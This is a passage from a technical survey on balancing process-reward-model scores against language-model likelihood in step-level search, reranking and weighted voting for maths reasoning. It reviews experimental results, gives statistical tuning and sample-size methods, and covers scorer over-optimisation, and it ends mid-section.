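The intervals overlap almost completely. A paired test is more sensitive because it uses only the problems where the two settings gave different results. The paper doesn't report which problems changed, but in the most favourable case, the bonus fixed two and broke none. An exact test then gives p = 0.5, since two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. If the bonus fixed five and broke three, p would be 0.73. The paper describes the result as a 4-point improvement, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a modest loss.

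The 50 problems were probably of ordinary difficulty, because the same search without a bonus solved 32.8% of all 500. On the full set, greedy decoding solved 27.4%, a beam search of width three solved 29.2%, and majority voting over five solutions solved 30.8%. Switching from greedy decoding to the search without a bonus therefore raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, more than the bonus appeared to add.

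Accuracy was the same at both positive weights. Evans and colleagues tried nothing larger, so accuracy at higher weights could have stayed the same, risen or fallen. If the search used total log-likelihoods, a weight of 0.1 could only change the choice between candidates with nearly equal likelihoods, and most of the answers may have been the same with and without the bonus.

The limit of 400 tokens per solution complicates the result further. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding generated an average of 652 tokens before its final answer to a MATH problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct may generate fewer, but the limit could still have cut off many of its solutions. A solution without a final answer counts as wrong, so a bonus that changes the length of solutions can change accuracy without improving the reasoning. It is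 hard to predict whether a bonus will make solutions longer or shorter. When Chegini and Feizi used a PRM to choose each step for the Qwen model, average length nearly doubled on GSM8K, from 159 to 311 tokens, but fell from 652 to 589 on MATH.

Evans and colleagues tested the bonus with one base model and one benchmark. They acknowledge that they used their available compute for a broad range of experiments instead of repeated runs.

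### From likelihood alone to the scorer alone

Three experiments compared combining likelihood and a correctness or progress score against using either one alone. Two are from 2023 and used models that are now far out of date, so their absolute accuracies matter less than the differences between the methods.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5-Large, a Google model with 778 million parameters, separately for each task. For each new step, the model sampled 20 candidates, and the system kept the one with the highest value of (1 − β) log p + βD. They trained the scorer D, which had about 340 million parameters, on data from failed solutions. An alignment program compared each failed solution with a reference solution to find the first wrong step.

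The researchers varied the bonus weight β from 0 to 1 on development questions and averaged accuracy over three runs. Accuracy rose as β increased from 0, peaked, and then fell. They conclude that a system should not discard likelihood entirely, because it reflects the reasoning ability the language model has learned.

On about 1,300 GSM8K test questions, accuracy was 27.5% with likelihood alone and 34.3% at β = 0.7, averaged over five runs. The 6.8-point difference is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reasoning also improved. Among 200 questions that both methods answered correctly, human annotators found a major mistake in 9% of the greedy solutions and 5% of the guided ones.

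*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) also found that a mixture worked best. The base model was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, which wrote each solution as a short Python program. Codex also scored the steps, using a different prompt that asked a multiple-choice question about whether the latest step was correct. The step score C was the probability of the answer "correct".

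They multiplied the step's likelihood by C after raising each to a power. In logarithms, this is a weighted sum of log p and log C. With equal weights, it ranks candidates in the same order as log p + log C, which is the formula that Bayes' rule gives for a calibrated score. The accuracies on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K were:

- likelihood alone: 77.1%
- equal weights: 80.2%
- correctness score alone: 74.5%

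Equal weights on likelihood and the correctness score beat likelihood alone by about two standard errors and the correctness score alone by about three and a half. Xie and colleagues report search accuracy only for these three settings, so the best weight on the correctness score could be higher or lower than equal weighting.

The paper also defines λ in two opposite ways. It is the power on the likelihood in the main equation, but the power on the correctness score in the analysis and the appendix. The accuracies above are unambiguous because the paper states which score each extreme setting used. The two definitions agree at 0.5, the value used in the main experiments.

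In the appendix, Xie and colleagues also found that the choice of λ made little difference to how well the mixture separated right solutions from wrong ones. This measurement pooled solutions to different questions, whereas a search compares candidates for the same question. That distinction may also explain why the correctness score, used alone, guided the search less well than likelihood did, even though it was better at separating right from wrong solutions across the benchmark.

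### Adding predicted progress to a proof search

The third experiment had the steepest drop in accuracy at the far end of the weight range. *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A proof in Lean is a sequence of commands called tactics. A language model called ReProver proposes tactics, and a search repeatedly picks the most promising unfinished proof to extend.

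The usual search picks the proof whose tactics have the highest cumulative log-probability. George and colleagues trained a second model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict how many steps remain. Its predictions were off by about three steps on average. They then ranked unfinished proofs by

(1 − α) · (cumulative log-probability) + α · N

where N is −2 times the predicted number of remaining steps, divided by the largest possible number. N is therefore 0 for a finished proof and −2 for the most distant one. The log-probability of each tactic is an average over its tokens, and the search adds up these averages.

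Dividing the formula by 1 − α, as for β earlier, gives the equivalent bonus weight λ. The third column below shows how much the score changes, on the log-probability scale, when the progress term goes from its minimum to its maximum. Pass rates are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| α | Equivalent λ | Largest effect of progress | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
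| 0 | 0 | 0 nats | 41.4% ± 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 nats | 45.2% ± 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 nats | 44.5% ± 0.5 |
| 1 | none | likelihood has no effect | 18.5% ± 1.1 |

A progress term worth at most half a nat raised the pass rate by 3.8 points. Making the term four times as strong changed the pass rate only by about as much as it varies between runs. Without likelihood, the search proved fewer than half as many theorems as it did with likelihood alone.

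The training data may explain the collapse. The predictor learned only from states on the way to a successful proof, so it had no examples of dead ends. It could easily predict that a dead end is two steps from completion. Likelihood would help keep the search away from such states, because they often result from tactics to which ReProver assigns low probability. George and colleagues did not test this explanation.

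They report the sweep on the test set itself, so the 45.2% may be slightly too high, and they don't state how many theorems the set contains. Their score uses only the latest prediction, so unlike a summed PRM bonus, it doesn't reward adding steps. Because Lean rejects invalid proofs, a bad scorer can slow the search but can't make a wrong proof count as a success. Written mathematics has no such check, so a bad scorer can select a wrong answer.

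### How much of the gain comes from the bonus

Many reported gains come from comparing guided search with ordinary decoding, which mixes the effect of the bonus with the effect of searching. The experiment by Xie and colleagues separates the two. Codex solved 72.0% of the GSM8K problems when it wrote a single program with ordinary decoding. Searching with likelihood alone raised this to 77.1%, and adding the correctness score raised it to 80.2%. The search therefore contributed 5.1 points of the 8.2-point gain, and the correctness score contributed 3.1.

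The search used about 27,700 tokens per question, including those the scorer read, compared with 300 for a single program. Majority voting over many programs was just as accurate, at 80.4%, with 7,400 tokens, about a quarter as many. In a later test with Llama 2, Xie and colleagues used a smaller search, took a vote among its final solutions, and gave this method and ordinary majority voting similar budgets. Their method solved 46.1% of GSM8K, compared with 41.8% for majority voting. It was 0.4 points behind on each of two sets of commonsense questions, which need fewer reasoning steps.

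In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the size of the gain depends heavily on what guided decoding is compared with. In the table, "likelihood only" means choosing each step with β = 0, and "guided" means choosing it with the tuned β. Majority voting used 40 samples with FLAN-T5 and 20 with LLaMA-7B.

| Base model and task | Greedy | Likelihood only | Guided | Majority vote | Guided, then vote |
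|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, GSM8K | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.3% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| FLAN-T5, SVAMP | 54.5% | 53.1% | 66.2% | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| FLAN-T5, MathQA-Gain | 76.5% | 52.9% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 84.4% |
| LLaMA-7B, GSM8K | 12.9% | 12.5% | 16.2% | 20.7% | 30.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, SVAMP | 32.8% | 39.6% | 49.7% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| LLaMA-7B, MultiArith | 54.0% | 57.9% | 84.9% | 78.9% | 94.6% |

Plain majority voting beat guided decoding for LLaMA-7B on GSM8K and SVAMP (299 elementary word problems). The paper states in its text that guided decoding won on SVAMP, but its reported accuracy there is 2.7 points lower than voting's. Voting over guided samples gave the best result in all six rows, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

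On MathQA-Gain, a set of problems about profit and loss, accuracy with the scorer was 31.2 points higher than with likelihood-only selection but just 7.6 points higher than with greedy decoding. Selecting the likeliest of 20 sampled steps was therefore much worse than greedy decoding, which shows that β = 0 can be a weak baseline that makes almost any bonus look good. A possible cause is that selecting by total log-probability favours short steps, and a program made of very short steps may leave something out, but Khalifa and colleagues don't investigate the drop.

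George and colleagues varied the number of sampled tactics in Lean while keeping α at 0.2. The search proved 42.9% of theorems with 8 samples, 45.2% with 32 and 47.2% with 128. With the progress term, a search with 8 samples did slightly better than a likelihood-only search with 32, which proved 41.4%. This comparison does not include the compute used to run the predictor.

### The effect of a worse scorer

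The benefit of a bonus weight depends on the scorer. When Khalifa and colleagues replaced their comparison-trained scorer with an ordinary classifier, accuracy on GSM8K development questions fell from 38.2% to 16.8%. A third scorer, trained on comparisons with a different loss function, reached 37.6%.

The classifier's 16.8% is well below the 27.5% that likelihood alone reached on the test questions. The two sets of questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that decoding with the classifier was less accurate than decoding with no scorer. Khalifa and colleagues report one accuracy for each loss and no separate sweep of β. A smaller weight would probably have reduced accuracy less, since a scorer has no influence at β = 0.

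The scorer's size mattered more on harder problems. With LLaMA-7B as the base model, a scorer with 110 million parameters was enough to beat majority voting by 0.7 points on MultiArith, which has simple problems. On the harder GSM8K, scorers with 110 million and 30 million parameters performed poorly.

The best weight also varied between base models that used similar scorers. On SVAMP, Khalifa and colleagues found the best β to be 0.8 for FLAN-T5 and 0.5 for LLaMA-7B. On GSM8K it was 0.7 for both. They tuned β together with the sampling temperature, so the base model may not account for the whole difference on SVAMP.

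When one model both writes and scores a solution, it may make the same mistakes in both steps. In an example from Xie and colleagues, Codex was asked whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The reference answer is yes, because Freya was a goddess of both war and love. Codex answered no, on the grounds that Freya is Norse while the others are Greek, and gave this reasoning a high score. It could also give sound work a low score over small details. One program correctly calculated how much yarn two people used, but scored low because it stored the fraction 1/4 under the name "yarn_mariah", as if the fraction were an amount of yarn.

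### Subtracting the base model's likelihood

In all the experiments so far, a higher likelihood under the base model raised a candidate's score. Chegini and Feizi obtained better results by making it lower the score. In their method, a small model samples k possible continuations, each usually 20 tokens long, and a much larger model computes the probability of each one. The system keeps the best continuation and repeats the process. The larger model generates no text and needs no training as a scorer.

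They tried two scores:

- the larger model's average log-probability per token
- the larger model's average minus the small model's average

The weight on the small model's likelihood is therefore either 0 or −1. No positive λ in the combined score corresponds to a weight of −1, because increasing λ only shrinks the likelihood's relative influence toward zero.

The table shows accuracy with 32 candidates for each continuation. The first model pair was Qwen2.5-1.5B guided by Qwen2.5-32B, and the second was Llama-3.2-1B guided by Llama-3.1-70B. In the PRM column, a 72-billion-parameter PRM chose each reasoning step without any likelihood term.

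| Small model and benchmark | Majority vote | PRM alone | Weight 0 | Weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 79.7% | 92.3% | 90.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen, MATH | 63.0% | 69.8% | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Minerva Math | 26.1% | 32.4% | 36.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 56.0% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 83.9% |
| Llama, MATH | 36.0% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| Llama, Minerva Math | 7.4% | 12.5% | 15.4% | 21.7% |

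Chegini and Feizi report that subtraction improved accuracy by an average of 2.8 points for the Qwen pair and 2.2 for the Llama pair. These averages cover 8, 16 and 32 candidates and weight all test sets equally, including two competition sets with only 40 and 30 questions. Without those two sets, the improvements are 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.9 for Llama, so the improvement doesn't depend on them.

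The advantage was smaller for a stronger base model. When Qwen2.5-72B guided Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over the five benchmarks was 62.3% at weight 0 and 63.7% at weight −1. The PRM alone reached 65.2%. On GSM8K, subtraction lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 91.7%.

One possible reason that subtracting the small model's log-likelihood helps comes from sampling. Suppose the small model proposes many candidates, as it does with draft steps in speculative decoding, and one is picked with probability proportional to P_large / P_small. This would cancel the small model's preferences and approximate a sample from the larger model. Chegini and Feizi instead take the candidate with the highest average log-ratio, so their rule only loosely follows this logic. They say it is meant to favour continuations where the larger model adds something to what the small model already prefers.

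This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the scorers supply different information. A larger language model's score already reflects whether a continuation is plausible, so the small model's likelihood may be redundant. The correctness scorer of Khalifa and colleagues and the progress predictor of George and colleagues were trained on narrower tasks, and likelihood may have supplied information they lacked. Chegini and Feizi did not subtract likelihood from a PRM score, and they tested no weights between 0 and −1 or above 0. It is therefore an open question whether a PRM works best with a positive, zero or negative likelihood term in this kind of search.

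### Whole solutions, steps and fixed-length pieces

The same score can raise or lower accuracy depending on how much text it covers. Chegini and Feizi also used the larger model's average log-probability to choose among finished solutions. On MATH with the Qwen pair, accuracy fell from 55.8% with 8 solutions to 52.6% with 32, while majority voting improved from 56.6% to 63.0%. When they used the score to choose 20-token pieces instead, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.4% as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. Pieces of 10 or 20 tokens worked about equally well on most benchmarks, but on MATH the Qwen pair did best with 50-token pieces.

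Chegini and Feizi chose fixed-length pieces because the likelihood of reasoning steps is biased by length. When they split greedy solutions into steps, the larger model gave longer steps a higher average probability per token. Dividing by length therefore doesn't make steps of different lengths comparable, and a system that adds this average to a PRM score could favour long steps. They compared steps from different problems, so part of the pattern may come from differences between the problems. Fixed-length pieces avoid the bias, but a piece can end in the middle of a calculation, where a PRM trained on complete steps may be unreliable.

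In *LEDOM* (2025), choosing among whole solutions appeared to work better than choosing step by step on the AIME 2024 competition. The scorer is a reverse language model, which predicts text from end to beginning and complements the ordinary forward likelihood. The OpenMath2 model scored 10.0% with greedy decoding, 16.7% when the scorer reranked finished solutions, and 6.7% when it guided a step-level beam search. *LEDOM* attributes the beam search's lower score to discarding partly correct solutions too early. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these figures correspond to three, five and two correct answers. On GSM8K and the AMC 2023 competition, the step-level search scored higher than reranking.

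### The experiments side by side

The gains below are in percentage points over likelihood alone, except in the last row, which uses the larger model's likelihood alone as the baseline. The weights can't be compared directly, because the scores have different ranges and the likelihoods are normalised differently.

| Experiment | Scorer | Form of the score | Best weight tried | Gain | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
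| Evans and colleagues, MATH500 | PRM with 7 billion parameters | log-likelihood + λ · (sum of step scores) | λ = 0.05 and 0.1, tied | 4 | 50 problems |
| Khalifa and colleagues, GSM8K with FLAN-T5 | Step scorer trained on comparisons | (1 − β) log p + βD | β = 0.7 (λ ≈ 2.3) | 6.8 | about 1,300 questions |
| Xie and colleagues, GSM8K | The base model with another prompt | weighted sum of log p and log C | equal weights (λ = 1) | 3.1 | 1,319 questions |
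| George and colleagues, Lean proofs | Predictor of remaining steps | (1 − α) · log-probability + αN | α = 0.2 (λ = 0.25) | 3.8 | not stated |
| Chegini and Feizi, three larger benchmarks | A larger language model | larger model's average log p minus the small model's | −1 on the small model's likelihood | 2.1 (Qwen), 2.9 (Llama) | 2,091 questions |

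## Setting the weight on held-out problems

The best weights in these experiments ranged from 0.05 to 4, and none is a safe default for a new system. A designer has to find the right λ on problems with known answers that are not used in the final evaluation. For reranking, one round of sampling is enough to calculate the accuracy at every weight.

### A procedure for reranking

1. Collect problems with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face and that neither model saw in training. Split them at random into a tuning set and a confirmation set.
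2. Sample N solutions to each problem, with the same N, prompt, temperature and length limit as in the finished system.
3. For each solution, save the total log-likelihood, the number of tokens, every step score and whether the final answer is right.
4. Fix the form of both terms: total or length-normalised log-likelihood, and the aggregation rule for the step scores.
5. Calculate accuracy on the tuning set for all values of λ and choose one.
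6. Apply that value once to the confirmation set, and compare it with λ = 0 and with majority voting.

Any rescaling in step 4 should use constants calculated once from the whole tuning set. If a system instead rescales each problem's log-likelihoods to a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.3 nats between nearly equal candidates on one problem could count as much as a gap of 10 nats on another. The same λ would then have a different strength on each problem.

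The confirmation set can give a fair test of λ only once. If the designer adjusts λ after a disappointing result, those problems become part of the tuning set, and another fair test needs new problems.

### Calculating accuracy for every weight at once

When the candidates are stored, each one's combined score is a straight line in λ, so the selected candidate changes only where two lines cross. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) used this property to develop a method for tuning translation systems. The following invented example applies it to two problems with three candidates each.

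| Candidate | Log-likelihood | Sum of step scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −40.0 | 3.0 | wrong |
| 1b | −40.6 | 4.5 | right |
| 1c | −43.0 | 6.0 | wrong |
| 2a | −30.0 | 4.0 | right |
| 2b | −31.0 | 4.5 | wrong |
| 2c | −31.2 | 5.0 | wrong |

On problem 1, candidate 1a ranks first at λ = 0 because it has the highest log-likelihood. Candidate 1b ties with it at λ = 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 and candidate 1c at λ = 3.0/3.0 = 1.0, so 1b moves into first place at 0.4. Only 1c has a higher step-score sum than 1b, and it overtakes 1b at λ = 2.4/1.5 = 1.6.

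On problem 2, candidate 2a leads at first. Candidate 2c overtakes it at 1.2/1.0 = 1.2, before 2b would at 1.0/0.5 = 2.0, so 2b never wins at any weight. Merging the crossing points of the two problems gives the accuracy for every λ:

| λ | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 1a, wrong | 2a, right | 1 of 2 |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | 1b, right | 2a, right | 2 of 2 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 1b, right | 2c, wrong | 1 of 2 |
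| above 1.6 | 1c, wrong | 2c, wrong | 0 of 2 |

Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) give an efficient version of this sweep in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*. It sorts a problem's candidates by slope, which here is the step-score sum, then goes through them once and discards any whose line is never on top. For 590 problems with 16 candidates each, the merged curve changes value at most 590 × 15 = 8,850 times, which an ordinary computer can handle in seconds.

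Accuracy is flat between crossings and jumps at them. Cer, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) point out in *Regularization and Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* that this rules out gradient descent, which needs a slope to follow.

The sweep also works with more than two terms if it varies the weights along one direction at a time. Macherey and colleagues combined 20 to 30 terms in their translation systems. In a PRM system, a useful third term might be the number of steps, since a negative weight on it would offset the bias of summed scores towards longer solutions. The program would find the best λ, then the best step weight at that λ, and repeat. This search can get stuck when only changing both weights at once would help. Cer and colleagues therefore searched along random directions, which raised their test scores by 0.98 and 0.61 BLEU points compared with changing one weight at a time.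 BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Choosing a value from the curve

The highest point on the curve is often due to luck. Suppose the bonus has no real effect, but as λ rises, the results on 36 of 300 tuning problems each change once, and each change is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The best weight will still beat λ = 0 by about four problems on average, an apparent gain of 1.4 percentage points. *Regularized Minimum Error Rate Training* also warns that Och's method is prone to overfitting because it does nothing to favour cautious weights.

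A weight from a flat stretch is a safer choice than one from a narrow peak. Macherey and colleagues merge neighbouring intervals that have the same number of errors, because a weight chosen from a wider interval may be more reliable. Cer and colleagues score each interval by the average result over a window of neighbouring intervals. This smoothing can prevent a bad choice, but too much of it hides the best weight. When they changed one weight at a time, averaging over three intervals raised BLEU from 30.8 to 31.7 on one test set and from 29.6 to 30.3 on another. When they searched in random directions, averaging brought no reliable further gain, and a window of seven lowered BLEU on the first set from 31.8 to 29.3.

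For example, a curve based on 600 problems might stay close to 62% for all weights from 0.3 to 3, except for a peak of 63% between 0.41 and 0.43, a difference of six correct answers. Because λ multiplies the step scores, the whole curve moves to weights twice as high if new solutions have likelihood gaps twice as large. The natural midpoint of the flat stretch is therefore the geometric mean, √(0.3 × 3) ≈ 0.95. A weight of 0.95 would stay on the flat stretch if the curve shifted threefold in either direction, but a 3% shift would move 0.42 off the peak.

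If the flat stretch reaches down to zero, the bonus isn't doing anything measurable, and the designer can save the cost of the PRM.

### How many problems the test needs

How many problems a paired test needs depends on how often the bonus changes the result. Let g be the share of problems that the bonus turns from wrong to right, and l the share that it turns from right to wrong. The number of problems needed is approximately

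n = [1.96 · √(g + l) + 0.84 · √(g + l − (g − l)²)]² / (g − l)²

The constant 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the test detects a real gain of this size four times out of five. If the bonus gains 8% of problems and loses 4%, then g + l is 0.12, g − l is 0.04, and n is about 590.

| Gained | Lost | Net gain | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
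| 4% | 0% | 4 points | 190 |
| 8% | 4% | 4 points | 590 |
| 12% | 8% | 4 points | 980 |
| 7% | 5% | 2 points | 2,350 |

The same net gain is harder to detect when the bonus also makes many correct answers wrong. Detecting half the net gain takes about four times as many problems if the same share of answers changes between right and wrong. Testing both weights on the same problems still takes far fewer problems than testing them on separate sets, where telling 32% from 36% would take about 2,200 problems for each weight.

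With the 50 problems that Evans and colleagues used, a test has only about 12% power to detect a true gain of 8% against a loss of 4%. Using all 500 MATH500 problems would raise the power to about 73%. A designer can estimate g and l from the tuning set at the chosen weight to decide how large the confirmation set must be. These estimates will be somewhat optimistic because the designer chose the weight for doing well on those same problems, so it is wise to add a margin to the set's size.

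Sampling several batches of candidates for each problem and averaging the results reduces sampling noise. It can't replace additional problems, because it gives no information about how the bonus works on problems outside the set.

### Why steering needs new runs

The exact sweep assumes that the candidates stay the same when λ changes, but in a steered search they can change too. The weight determines which partial solutions the search keeps, and the base model writes its next steps from those. A search run at λ = 0.5 may drop the first steps of a solution that would have won at λ = 2, so the full solution never becomes a candidate. Cettolo and Federico (2004), in *Minimum Error Training of Log-Linear Translation Models*, pointed out this interaction between the weights and beam search in translation systems.

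Macherey and colleagues tuned their weights on the 50 best translations of each sentence. When they ran the translation system again with the new weights, BLEU on the same sentences fell by more than 27 points. The new weights were excellent for choosing among the stored translations, but they led the search to bad translations that were not in the lists. The usual remedy is to add the new translations to the stored ones, tune again and repeat until nothing changes. The system recovered from the loss by the fifth round. When the stored set was a compact graph that encoded an enormous number of translations, BLEU fell by less than half a point in the first round.

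For PRM steering, the simplest reliable method is to run the complete search on the same tuning problems at a few widely spaced weights, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Each run has to repeat the step sampling, PRM scoring and pruning. Steering takes 288 PRM calls per problem, as given earlier, so testing five weights on 590 problems takes about 850,000 calls. Reranking takes 16 calls per problem, or 9,440 in total for all the weights.

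Stored runs can still save some of this work. Every pruning decision has a crossing point, the weight at which the decision flips. In the egg problem, after "13 eggs left", the wrong next step leads by 1.10 nats and the correct one has a step score 0.84 higher, so the crossing point is λ = 1.31. A search that keeps one partial solution and ran at λ = 1 would make the same choice there at any weight up to 1.31. If a new weight crosses no such point during the run, and the random seeds are the same, the run would be identical. If it does cross one, the system only has to repeat the part after the first changed decision.

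The weight used to choose among finished solutions can differ from the weight used to steer the search. Once a search ends, its finished solutions are a fixed set, so the exact sweep applies to them.

### When to set the weight again

The best weight can change with a new base model, which changes the likelihoods, or a new PRM, which changes the spread and reliability of the step scores. Khalifa and colleagues found different best weights for two base models on the same task. Changes in the typical length of solutions or the rule for splitting them into steps also alter the balance between the likelihood and the PRM score. Harder problems can change the best weight even when that balance stays the same, because both the base model and the PRM are less reliable on them.

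A designer can check the balance between likelihood and step scores without labelled answers. For each new problem, the program compares the most likely candidate with the one that has the highest step-score sum, and calculates λ*, the weight at which the choice between them flips. If the median λ* has risen from 0.5 to 2, the old weight has only about a quarter of its former influence. This check doesn't detect whether the PRM has become less accurate, so the designer needs a new labelled set when the subject or difficulty changes.

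### Learning how much each vote should count

In voting, the number of solutions with the same answer takes the place of likelihood. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived how much a vote should count when its solution has a PRM score of p:

w = log [P(p | right) / P(p | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

The first part compares how common the score is among right and wrong solutions. In the second part, q is the base model's chance of answering the problem correctly and m is the number of different answers in the sample. The derivation assumes that the solutions are independent and that all wrong answers are equally likely.

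The weight can be negative. With q = 0.4 and five different answers, the second part is 0.98. A score that is ten times as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones contributes −2.30, for a total of −1.32. Each additional solution with that score makes its answer less credible. In ordinary weighted voting, which adds up the raw PRM scores, every additional vote helps an answer.

When Kuang and colleagues estimated these weights for several pairs of base model and PRM, the curves differed greatly from pair to pair, and low scores consistently received negative weights. They then fitted two simple formulas with a single adjustable cut-off b:

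- linear weight: p − b
- logit weight: log[p/(1 − p)] − log[b/(1 − b)]

Solutions that score below b count against their answer. Much like λ, this cut-off sets the balance between the number of votes and their quality. Suppose six solutions with a score of 0.3 give one answer and two solutions with a score of 0.8 give another. Adding raw scores favours the first answer by 1.8 to 1.6. With linear weights and b = 0.4, the totals are −0.6 and 0.8, so the second answer wins.

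Kuang and colleagues tested five base models with seven PRMs, sampling 32 solutions per question. For each pair of base model and PRM, they chose the weight b on 1,000 questions from the MATH training set and tested it on about 5,500 other questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five base models for four of the PRMs. The last column uses weights estimated separately for each question from its known answer, which a real system would not have.

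| PRM | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Raw-score vote | Logit weights | Weights fitted to each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 PRM, Mistral data | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 PRM, DeepSeek data | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |

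Learned weights gave the best practical result in every row, but they helped little with the weakest PRM. Across all 35 pairs, logit weights matched raw-score voting with about 37% as many samples. On MATH500, with only 100 questions for choosing b, they needed about 21% as many. Their accuracy advantage over raw-score voting was smaller on MATH500, and it was less than one point for the two Llama PRMs.

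The cut-off also transferred fairly well between subjects. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a multi-subject PRM, Kuang and colleagues fitted b on about 50 questions from one subject and tested it on the others. Logit weights averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for raw-score voting, and did better whichever of the 11 subjects was used for fitting. Linear weights were less dependable. When fitted on health questions, they reached 55.2%, compared with 56.8% for raw-score voting.

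If one cut-off b applies to every problem, all the solutions to a hard problem may score below it. Every total is then negative, which gives an advantage to the answer with the fewest votes. With b = 0.4, for example, six solutions that each score 0.3 total −0.6, so their answer loses to a lone solution that scores 0.1 and totals −0.3. Kuang and colleagues found that the ideal weights vary widely between questions, and their attempts to train a model to predict these weights for each question failed. A designer who uses negative weights could fall back on majority voting whenever no solution passes the cut-off.

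### Adjusting votes by pairwise comparison

Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, add PRM evidence to the logarithm of the vote without fitting a weight at all. Their method compares every solution that supports one answer with every solution that supports another and records which has the higher score. For answers u and v,

Y(u, v) = (share of pairs that u wins) − (share of pairs that v wins)

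The method averages Y over all competing answers, giving more weight to those with more votes. The result, which lies between −1 and 1, is the answer's comparative advantage, and the final score is

log(votes for the answer) + comparative advantage

The votes can be a plain count or a sum of PRM scores. Summing the scores applies the tilted distribution to answers instead of solutions, with the bonus weight fixed at 1.

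Suppose answer A has ten votes and answer B has four. B's solution has the higher score in 30 of the 40 pairs, so B's advantage is 0.5 and A's is −0.5. A's final score is 2.30 − 0.5 = 1.80 and B's is 1.39 + 0.5 = 1.89, so B wins. With two answers, the adjustment cannot overturn a majority larger than e² (about 7.4) to 1. Because the comparisons use only the order of the scores, stretching or compressing the PRM's scale doesn't change the adjustment, which makes a fixed weight easier to justify here than for summed step scores.

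Hua and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scoring each solution by the product of its step scores. Three older mathematics models served as base models and generated 64 solutions per problem for MATH and 128 for two other collections. The table shows average accuracy over the three collections.

| Base model | Vote weighted by PRM scores | With pairwise adjustment |
|---|---|---|
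| InternLM2-Math-Plus-1.8B | 25.8% | 27.7% |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-RL-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The largest gain was on the 387 problems of MathOdyssey, where accuracy for the larger InternLM model rose from 34.3% to 38.8%. On MATH, PRM best-of-N still scored slightly higher for the DeepSeek model, with 62.8% against 62.4%.

Hua and colleagues tested the effect of a bad scorer by shuffling the scores used in the comparisons and leaving the votes unchanged. For the larger InternLM model, completely shuffled scores lowered average accuracy by 0.5 points, while the real scores raised it by 2.2. On MATH, the scores had to rank about 56% of right-wrong pairs correctly for the adjustment not to lower this model's accuracy, and about 63% for the DeepSeek model. A fixed weight of 1 therefore loses little accuracy when the scorer is poor, but the best weight probably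 differs between models. A designer with labelled problems could multiply the comparative advantage by λ and tune λ with the exact sweep, since each answer's score is again linear in λ.

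## When the scorer is over-optimised: signs and remedies

A PRM's score for a solution depends on both the solution's quality and the PRM's error. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates therefore favours solutions that the PRM scores too highly as well as good ones. This is known as the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most. Over-optimisation begins when stronger selection still raises the score but no longer raises accuracy.

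### How selection favours errors

Suppose candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a PRM adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation. If a system picks the candidate with the highest PRM score, that score averages 1.46 among 4 candidates and 3.31 among 64. On average, half of the score is error, so it exceeds the chosen candidate's true quality by 0.73 with 4 candidates and by 1.66 with 64.

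Adding the log-likelihood weakens this effect. The table shows the average error in the winner's PRM score if log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 3 nats and are unrelated to quality.

| Bonus weight λ | Error with 4 candidates | Error with 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.62 |
| PRM score alone | 0.73 | 1.66 |

With 4 candidates, raising the bonus weight from 1 to 10 adds as much error as sampling 64 candidates at a weight of 1. Widening the beam also adds error, because the search compares more partial solutions at every step.

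The winner's true quality rises as much as the error does, so harder selection still helps in this example. Accuracy falls only when mistakes are unusually common among the very highest scores. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 50% of samples and makes an ordinary mistake in 48%. In the other 2%, it writes a wrong solution that the PRM scores above everything else. Best-of-N succeeds if the N samples include at least one correct solution and no misleading ones, which happens with probability 0.98^N − 0.48^N.

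| Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 27% |

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

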